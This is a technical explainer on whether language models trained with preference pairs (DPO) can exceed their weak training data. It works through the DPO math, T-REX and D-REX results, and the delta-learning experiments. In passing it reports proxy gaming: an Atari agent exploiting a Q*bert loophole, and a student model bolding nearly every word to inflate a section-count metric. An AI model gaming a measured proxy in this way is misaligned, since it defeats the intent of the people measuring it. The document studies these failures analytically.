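# Learning from weak supervision through preference pairs: can a model exceed the quality of its training data?

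## Imitation, preference pairs and the limit set by training data

Preference tuning trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Developers have mostly assumed that both stages need examples at least as good as what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference tuning can work without such examples. They call it delta learning when a model improves through the difference between two responses that are no better than its own.

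The first example uses Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model with eight billion parameters (8B), which solves 76.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths. A Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters (3B) solves 75.7%. Fine-tuning the 8B model to imitate the 3B model's answers lowered its score to 70.3%. Training it to prefer those answers over the answers of a 1B model, which solves only 44.4%, raised its score to 81.5% and also raised its average over eleven benchmarks. The 8B model is called the student, and the 3B and 1B models are called generators because they write the responses in the training data. Each pair contains a better response, called the chosen response, and a worse one, called the rejected response. The quality gap, or delta, is the difference between them on some measure of quality.

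Both training runs used the 3B model's answers. Imitating those answers lowered the score by 5.7 points, but preference tuning, which added only a set of worse answers, raised it by 5.5. Both methods work by changing the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, so the explanation starts with those probabilities.

### What imitation does to a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

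$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 therefore has probability 0.1. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes tiny, so training works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

SFT adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make the example responses in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ more probable. It minimises

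$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that the example actually contains. After a few thousand examples, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, the student's output takes on their format and phrasing.

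No term in this loss refers to correctness. If a generator gets a quarter of its maths problems wrong, the student lowers its loss by making those wrong solutions probable as well. With unlimited data from a generator $\pi_g$, the loss on a prompt splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_g}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(\pi_g) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_g \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(\pi_g)$ measures the generator's randomness, which training the student cannot change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the generator's, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The student therefore minimizes this loss by copying the generator exactly, including its mistakes.

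In practice, a student trained on a weaker model's answers remains far from an exact copy of that model, but it does become more like it. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8B student on the 1B model's answers, its GSM8K score fell from 76.0% to 46.4%, two points above the 1B model's score. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from the problem that training a strong student directly on weaker models limits it to a lower level of performance and damages its existing general ability.

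The pull toward the generator's level does not explain the fall to 70.3%, because the student started only 0.3 points ahead of the 3B model and ended more than five points below it. Experiments in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggest another cause. The experimenters fine-tuned several students on other models' replies to ordinary chat prompts and then tested them on maths. Qwen students lost ability even when the replies came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger than the students. The experimenters tentatively suggest that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Their best evidence is that a little further training on the student's own earlier chat replies, unrelated to the test problems, usually restored most of the lost performance.

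Two other results fit this account, or at least show that imitating a strong generator can still make a student worse. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), 7B and 32B coding models imitated solutions by Claude, Codex and Grok, and all six students scored below their starting points on a set of Python exercises. Some drops were only two or three points and could individually be noise, but all six scores fell. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented family of models, reports a similar drop after a 7B student was fine-tuned further on reasoning by Qwen3 32B. The student's average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2. The developers conjecture that the new examples were weaker than the ones the student had already learned from.

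SFT on complete responses strongly tends to limit a model to the generator's level, but this limit is not absolute. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weaker models can improve stronger students during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In that setting, one part of the student's loss can train it to match a weaker model's predictions while the other part trains it on the text itself, so the student does not learn only from the weaker model. A strong model fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels can also outperform that weaker model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes this effect, called weak-to-strong generalization, for a GPT-4-level student and a GPT-2-level supervisor.

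### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

*What Broke & Why* observes that imitation can reach anything someone can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge. A preference pair records a judgment. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, and making one requires only deciding which response is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

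To learn from pairs, researchers need a model of how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_c$ to $y_r$ depends on the two rewards:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

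The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0.

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.73 for responses with rewards 2 and 1, and also for responses with rewards −5 and −6. Rafailov and colleagues state a lemma that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to all the rewards leaves every preference unchanged. A preference pair therefore doesn't show how good its responses are in absolute terms, and both may be bad.

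A pair of poor responses may not help a good student. The difference between a bad answer and a worse one may be irrelevant to the difference between a good answer and a better one, in which case training on the pair teaches the student nothing useful. Much of the dispute about learning from weak pairs is about whether the direction of improvement carries over, which is an empirical question.

Before 2023, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, to score responses so that the chosen ones come out ahead. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry model in logarithmic form:

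$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right].$$

They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

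Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the student taken before this stage, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the student's output close to text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the student from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The procedure works, but it requires several large models and continually sampling new responses during training.

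### From the reward model to DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Their derivation begins with a known result. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. The quantity $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Solving the equation for the reward gives

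$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, and the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

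Each logarithm is a log-ratio: it records how much more or less probable a response has become since training began. The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, $m$, and the loss falls as the margin grows. For a single pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

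Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ determines how strongly the pair affects the update.

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$. At the start the student equals the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the weight is 0.5. After some training, the chosen response's log-ratio has risen by 2, which makes that response about 7.4 times as probable as before. The rejected response's log-ratio has fallen by 3, which makes that response about a twentieth as probable as before. The margin is now $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, about three quarters of its initial value. At a margin of 3 the weight would be below 0.05, and the pair would have almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues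 found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The loss constrains only the difference between the log-ratios. The margin would also be 0.5 if the chosen response's log-ratio fell by 1 and the rejected one's fell by 6.

SFT on the chosen response would keep only the upward push. DPO pushes features that the two responses share up through one term and down through the other, and these pushes largely cancel. In the opening example, this suggests that habits common to the 3B and 1B models, including some shared mistakes, affect the student less than the habits that differ between them. This is an intuition about the gradient, and it doesn't guarantee that the differences between the two models are worth learning.

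In the original recipe, the reference model writes both responses and people mark the better one. The loss can also take responses from other sources, as it does in delta learning. Geng and colleagues also use a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, because judges tend to favour long answers and the normalisation reduces that bias. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the model family that includes the 8B student, compares the two versions on an early model that averaged 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered the average to 55.2, while the best length-normalised run raised it to 57.3. That run used $\beta = 5$, which makes sense only for per-token log-ratios and is not comparable with the 0.1 above.

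### Strong writers and a strong judge

A person or a model still has to write the responses and decide which is better. For openly documented models, the common method goes back to *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset in which four models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. For the detailed ratings, GPT-4 received all four answers at once so that it could compare them and score more consistently.

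*Tulu 3* built on this pipeline. For each prompt, it collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool. GPT-4o acted as the judge, meaning a model asked to score or rank responses, and rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one, and a random pick from the lower-rated ones became the rejected one. For some prompts the student wrote one of the responses, which improved results. The final mix for the 8B model held 271,409 pairs. Geng and colleagues count 22 models in the pool, including GPT-4o and models with more than 70 billion parameters, and put the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at about $10,000.

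The choice among strong judges seems to matter little. When the developers tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting students averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. The weakest result came with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. That model is still far larger than an 8B student, so the comparison doesn't show how the pipeline performs when the judge is no better than the student.

A developer of an 8B model can pay for GPT-4o's ratings, but a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to write the responses or rank them. Human experts can take over only on tasks that they can still do or check. Geng and colleagues give formulating a unified theory of physics as an example of a task beyond them. The pipeline still partly works without a stronger model or expert, because ranking is often easier than writing and a judge at the student's own level can still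 catch large differences. But the chosen responses are no longer better than what the student can already write, and the judge is least reliable on the hardest prompts, where guidance would help most.

Shortages also arise well below the frontier. The *Olmo 3* developers wanted pairs that contained long written-out reasoning, but they note that few open models produced such reasoning visibly. Without a varied pool of models, they judged the pipeline a poor fit and instead paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. They were following Geng and colleagues, who mark the larger model's response as chosen without judging either one. This method also allows both generators to be small.

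### Three meanings of exceeding the data

The claim that a student exceeds its training data can mean that it writes a better response than the chosen one on a given prompt, that it outscores the generator of the chosen responses on one task, or that it outscores that generator on average across many tasks. These claims need different evidence, and a student can satisfy one while failing another.

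In the opening example, the clearest evidence comes from a single task, GSM8K, where the student finished at 81.5% and the 3B generator scored 75.7%. The student also finished ahead on average over eleven benchmarks, 61.1 to 55.5, but it had started ahead, at 57.2. Since it could have exceeded the generator's average without improving, its 3.9-point gain over its own starting score is more informative than its lead over the generator.

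In another run by Geng and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. This run shows the difference between the meanings more clearly. MATH is a benchmark of harder mathematics problems.

| | Generator of chosen responses | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| MATH | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |

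The student overtook its generator on GSM8K and on average, but stayed more than 20 points behind on MATH. The generator was twice as accurate as the student on MATH, so the student's 11.4-point improvement there is not evidence of learning from weak data. The student finished ahead of the generator on seven of the eleven benchmarks. It had already led on four of those before training, so preference tuning put it ahead on three.

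In *Olmo 3*, preference tuning on the Qwen3 pairs raised the student's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while imitating the chosen responses from the same pairs lowered it. The tuned student still averaged far below the model that generated those responses, which scored 83.2, but slightly outscored it on one coding benchmark, 91.5 to 90.9.

Benchmark averages are weaker evidence about individual prompts. A lead of 5.8 points on GSM8K implies that the student is right and the generator is wrong on at least 5.8% of the test problems, but the chosen responses answer training prompts. In the judge-based pipeline, the chosen response is also the best of four, so it may be better than what its generator usually writes. A student could therefore outscore every model in the pool and still fall short of the responses it learned from. When one generator writes all the chosen responses, its benchmark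 score is a reasonable proxy for their average quality, but not for the quality of each response. Showing that a student beats the chosen response on a particular prompt requires a measure that scores each response separately, and for most open-ended requests the only such measure is another judge's rating.

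## Controlled tests of learning from two weak responses

Learning from poor examples by comparing them predates delta learning. In robotics and game playing, an agent that copies a mediocre demonstrator usually does no better than the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which avoids this limit by learning from a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best.

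### Ranked demonstrations in games and simulated robots

T-REX starts from a few recorded attempts at a task, all of which may be poor. A neural network assigns a reward to every state of the game, and training adjusts the network until higher-ranked recordings have larger total rewards. The loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the total reward of a recording instead of the reward of a response. To get enough comparisons from so few recordings, the experimenters mostly trained on short clips cut from them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new agent to maximize this inferred reward. They never gave the agent the real score and also blanked it out on the screen.

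For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used twelve recordings from partly trained agents, which give 66 possible comparisons. In Breakout, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, the best recording scored 32 points. An agent that imitated the recordings scored 13, slightly below their average, while the T-REX agent scored 221. The inferred reward was highest on screens where many bricks were gone. Such a reward keeps rising past the point where the best recording ends, so the agent can earn more by outperforming it. The T-REX agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, although each figure is the best of three training runs.

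The method failed in Hero, a maze game, where the agent scored nothing and the best recording scored 13,235. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 32,346 against a best recording of 800, but it did so by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick absent from the recordings. The inferred reward tracked the real Q\*bert score poorly, so the agent's high score is not evidence that the network had learned what made some recordings better.

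T-REX tolerated some errors in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, it still worked with wrong labels on up to about 15% of pairs. When crowdworkers ranked the Atari recordings, they ordered 59% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the agent still beat the best recording in five of eight games. Another test replaced the ranking with the order in which a learning robot had produced its attempts. On a simulated running robot, the best attempt covered a distance of 12.5, while T-REX reached 46.9 with the true ranking and 51.4 with the chronological order.

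A second paper by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a supplied ranking. Its method, D-REX, first trains an agent to imitate the demonstrations, then makes that imitator worse by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. More noise almost always means worse play, so D-REX ranks the resulting play by noise level and passes the ranking to T-REX. On the running robot, the demonstration scored 188, the imitator −116 and the D-REX agent 973. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. It lost badly at Pong, and its very high score in Q\*bert came from a known loophole in the game.

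The same paper gives a condition that guarantees improvement over the demonstrator, for rewards that are a weighted sum of features of the state:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the total reward of the best possible behaviour, $J(\pi^*)$, minus the average total reward of the demonstrations, $J(\mathcal{D})$. On the right side, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the inferred reward in any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from the best behaviour. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in a single state requires a shortfall of more than 2. The guarantee therefore holds most easily when the demonstrations are far from the best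 possible performance and the inferred reward is accurate.

D-REX resembles delta learning with the size heuristic, since both produce worse examples with little effort and assume the ranking is correct. But the game-playing agent started without any skill that poor examples could damage, and it practised in the game while it learned. A language model trained with DPO starts at or above the level of its data and sees only a fixed set of responses. The game results show that a ranking of poor examples can point toward better behaviour, but not whether a student that is already better than the examples can use that information.

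### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of a utility $\mu(x,y)$, which measures how good response $y$ is for prompt $x$. It may stand for human preference or for any other quantity that someone wants to increase. The hypothesis is that there exist natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, that satisfy two conditions for a given student:

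1. **Low absolute utility.** The utility of the chosen response is no higher than the student's current capability, so SFT on that response harms the student or at best does not help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference tuning on the pair improves the student beyond the utility of the chosen response.

The first condition links the weakness of the responses to a drop in the student's scores after SFT. But imitating a much stronger model can have the same effect, as the Qwen3 32B example showed, so showing that the responses were weak requires separate evidence. As before, the second condition is informative only if the student also improves on its starting level.

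The hypothesis asserts only that such pairs exist, so one convincing dataset would confirm it and no number of failures would refute it. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports one failure, in which training an 8B student to prefer a 7B search model's answers to a 3B search model's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues trained a 1B student on responses from several fixed pairs of models, and its average score fell by 0.14 points. The original dataset, with responses from many models ranked by a judge, raised it by 4.80 points. In every fixed pair, the model that wrote the chosen responses was larger than the student, so this result is evidence against building datasets from fixed pairs more than against the hypothesis as stated.

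Other wordings of the hypothesis make stronger claims. In an earlier workshop abstract, Geng and colleagues wrote that models improve "solely from the relative quality difference" between responses. In their July 2026 slides, *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) shorten the hypothesis to the claim that the relative gap matters more than the top absolute quality. Testing this requires datasets that vary both. The three experiments below test the narrower claim that suitable pairs exist.

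### Answers from older models

The first experiment used UltraFeedback and its GPT-4 scores. Geng and colleagues removed all answers from models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two models' answers. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the largest WizardLM model, and left fourteen older models such as Alpaca 7B, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 33B. In each remaining pair, the chosen response was the one GPT-4 had scored highest, and the rejected response had a lower score.

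The students were two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B (rated 1103) and Llama 3.1 8B (rated 1176). The best remaining generator, Vicuna 33B, was rated 1091. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the 3B student to Vicuna in about 52% of comparisons and the 8B student in about 62%. The data were thus clearly weak for the 8B student, but the best generator was nearly as good as the 3B student. The chosen responses may be somewhat better than these ratings suggest because they were picked by score.

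Each student went through SFT on the chosen responses and, separately, DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks covering knowledge, maths, reasoning, truthfulness, coding and instruction-following.

| Student | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitation lowered the 8B student's average score by 7.8 points, and more than half of that drop came from two instruction-following benchmarks. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions on things like length and format, its score fell from 78.2 to 59.9. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the student's responses with another model's, it fell from 24.9 to 8.9.

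The benefit of DPO is much smaller. The 8B student gained 0.6 points on average and improved on six of the eight benchmarks. Its IFEval score rose by 2.9 points, and without that benchmark the average gain would be about 0.3. Scores for knowledge and grade-school maths each rose by only 0.2, and the coding score fell by 1.2. The 3B student gained 1.2 points on average, with gains of 2.6 on harder maths problems and 3.0 on truthfulness.

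Interpreting a gain of 0.6 points requires an estimate of how much the average varies between training runs, but Geng and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars for this experiment. They cite the Tülu 3 developers' finding that results can depend on the random seed, and they trained their later large-scale recipe with five seeds, but did so to keep the best run. In the first experiment, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO, and they mention no separate data for choosing among them. If training had no benefit and only scattered the average around its starting value with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of eight runs would typically land about 0.6 points above the start. The true spread is unknown and may be smaller, but selection alone could produce a gain as large as the one reported for the 8B student.

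The experiment also has no run with the labels reversed, so it cannot separate the effect of the ordering from other effects of DPO. GPT-4 provided the ordering, so even if the gains are real, the experiment shows only that weak responses can be useful when a capable judge ranks them.

### Counting bold sections

In their second experiment, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in a response as the utility. They took prompts from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data and added a request to include bolded sections. Llama 3.2 3B, which was also the student model, then wrote responses under a stricter instruction that specified the exact number of sections. A program checked the counts, and the final dataset had 16,384 examples.

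Before training, the student wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections per response, so a response with three sections is weak by this measure and one with two is weaker. The experimenters used DPO to train the student to prefer three sections to two. One control reversed the labels, so that two sections were preferred to three, and the other paired responses that both had three.

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
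|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

The controls make this the cleanest of the three experiments. The counts of 81.1 and 1.1 sections come from the same kinds of response with the preference labels swapped, and random variation between runs could hardly explain a difference of 80 sections. Pairs without a gap left the count almost unchanged, so DPO does not add bold text by itself. If the section count is the utility, both conditions of the hypothesis hold here, because imitating three-section responses reduced the number of sections and preferring them to two-section responses raised it far above three.

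What the student learned to write was not a better-organised answer. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the count rises from 5 to 89 because the student makes nearly every word bold. The pairs contained no information about where to stop, since three sections always beat two and no response with too many sections ever appeared as the rejected one. A reader would judge the new answers much worse than the old ones, even though the measured utility is fourteen times as high. (Why DPO goes so far past its examples is a matter of its loss, which the next section takes up.)

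This result closely resembles T-REX's in Q\*bert, where training also raised a number far beyond the best example in a way that the examples didn't contain. The test also didn't require the student to learn a new skill, because it could already write bold text and only needed to do it more often. It therefore doesn't show that a gap between two weak proofs would teach a student to write a better proof.

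SFT also overshot its training data on this measure. Training on nine-section responses produced responses that averaged 24.6 sections, and the paper doesn't explain why. A few responses with hundreds of bold words could have raised the average, so the typical response may have stayed closer to nine. A student's average can therefore exceed that of its training data for reasons unrelated to preference pairs.

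### A model's own answers against a smaller model's

The third experiment tested general quality again, with stricter control over the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues sampled 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. For each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B generated the chosen response by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and Llama 3.2 3B generated the rejected one the same way. The student was the 8B model itself, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write.

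No judge took part, and the size heuristic set the labels. Some labels were bound to be wrong, because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* gives a sense of how often this can happen. On reasoning questions in that work, where known answers could tell the two responses apart, the larger model's response was the right one to prefer in about two thirds of cases. The proportion depends on the models and the task, and most pairs there could not be checked this way because both answers were wrong. (Pairs of wrong answers can carry useful information of their own, to which a later section returns.)

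The student started with an average of 63.9 on the same eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO raised it to 64.3. When the experimenters reversed the labels, so that the student learned to prefer the 3B model's answers, the average fell to 63.2.

The 0.4-point gain is even smaller than the one in the first experiment, though it is spread more evenly. Scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks and fell by 1.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. All eight scores come from one trained model, so they are not independent. If they were, and each was equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven would rise about 3.5% of the time, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. This experiment also has no repeated runs or error bars.

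The experimenters selected settings more carefully this time, choosing the learning rate and $\beta$ by GSM8K accuracy alone. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks, which played no part in the choice, is still a little over 0.4. GSM8K accuracy rose from 83.7 to 84.2, or about seven more correct answers on the 1,319 test problems.

Comparing the two DPO runs gives better evidence than comparing either with the starting model, because both runs used the same prompts and responses. They ended 1.1 points apart, and the run with the correct order scored higher on maths, coding, truthfulness and both instruction-following benchmarks. This is consistent with the ordering carrying real information about quality, and is evidence against the idea that DPO training on these responses would have helped in either order.

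But the SFT result is a reason for caution about differences of this size. Fine-tuning the student on its own greedy answers, which contain nothing it could not already write, changed the average by 1.2 points. That is more than the gain from DPO and slightly more than the 1.1-point difference between the two orderings. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student overfitted to these answers at the expense of broader ability. Running each condition several times with different seeds would show whether the 1.1-point difference is stable.

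The effects may be small partly because of the students. Meta had already preference-tuned the Llama models in the first and third experiments, whereas Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the student in the opening example, had been through SFT only and had more room to improve. Its average gain of 3.9 points is harder to dismiss, but its 3B generator scored 39.6% on MATH, against the student's 31.2%. In the third experiment the student wrote the chosen responses itself, which rules out such an advantage, and its gain over the starting model was the smallest of the three.

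## What the preference objective learns from two fixed sources

In data built with the size heuristic, one generator, C, writes every chosen response, and another, R, writes every rejected one. For such data, a formula describes the student that perfect DPO training would produce. It shows how a student can outperform both generators, and also that DPO strengthens every difference between them, useful or not.

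### Guessing which generator wrote which response

Fix a prompt, and let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that C and R write the response $y$. A classifier sees two responses, $a$ and $b$, without labels and has to guess which is the chosen one. Either C wrote $a$ and R wrote $b$, which has probability $p_C(a)\,p_R(b)$, or C wrote $b$ and R wrote $a$, which has probability $p_C(b)\,p_R(a)$. The best possible estimate is therefore

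$$P(a \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b) + p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \ln\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right).$$

If C is three times as likely as R to write $a$, and the two are equally likely to write $b$, then $a$ is the chosen response with probability 75%.

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ in place of the reward. It holds even though nobody expressed a preference, because it follows from how the pairs came about. DPO makes its own estimate of the same label, $\sigma$ of the difference between two terms of the form $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and its loss is lowest when that estimate equals the true probability. The two expressions must then agree for every pair of responses, which is possible only if

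$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) proves this result in a different way. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026), when two fixed models write all the responses, the reward that best explains the labels is the same log-ratio.

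The objective raises the probability of responses that are more typical of C than of R. The formula doesn't include quality, so the student improves only if those responses tend to be better than the ones more typical of R, however good either generator is in absolute terms.

The derivation assumes that C and R generate responses independently given the prompt. The size heuristic satisfies this assumption because neither model is given the other's response. A judge who compares the responses before labeling them violates the assumption, because each label depends on both responses. For general preferences like these, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO usually has no closed-form optimum, only a condition that the optimum must satisfy.

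The other assumptions are stronger. The data must be unlimited, so that the pairs cover every response the student could write. The student must be able to take on any set of probabilities, and training must continue until the loss reaches its minimum. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ran a test that comes close to meeting all of these assumptions. Their model was a list of numbers, one for each possible response. They fixed a reference and a target, used the reference as the source of chosen responses, and computed which source of rejected responses should lead DPO to the target. DPO converged to the target, while four other preference losses ended further from it.

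### A worked example with one trait

Suppose good answers often end by checking the result. The student does this in 60% of its answers, generator C in 50%, and generator R in 40%. C and R differ in no other way.

In 30% of pairs only the chosen response has the check (0.5 × 0.6), and in 20% only the rejected one does (0.5 × 0.4). In the other half, both responses have it or neither does, so those pairs give no information about the trait. Where the responses differ, the one with the check is chosen 1.5 times as often as it is rejected (30 to 20). The formula multiplies the student's odds of checking by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. A student that starts at 60% has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so with $\beta = 1$ its odds become 2.25, or a rate of 69%. The first row of the table shows how the result grows as $\beta$ falls.

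| Rate in C and R | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 69% | 77% | 99% |
| 50% and 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% and 50% | 50% | 40% | 3% |

Imitating C perfectly would leave the student at 50%, but learning to prefer C to R takes it above 60%, even though both generators check their work less often than the student does. Much worse generators would work equally well, because rates of 10% and 7% also give odds that differ by a factor of about 1.5. If both generators have the same rate, high or low, the student's rate doesn't change. Reversing the labels lowers the student's odds by the same factor that correct labels raise them by.

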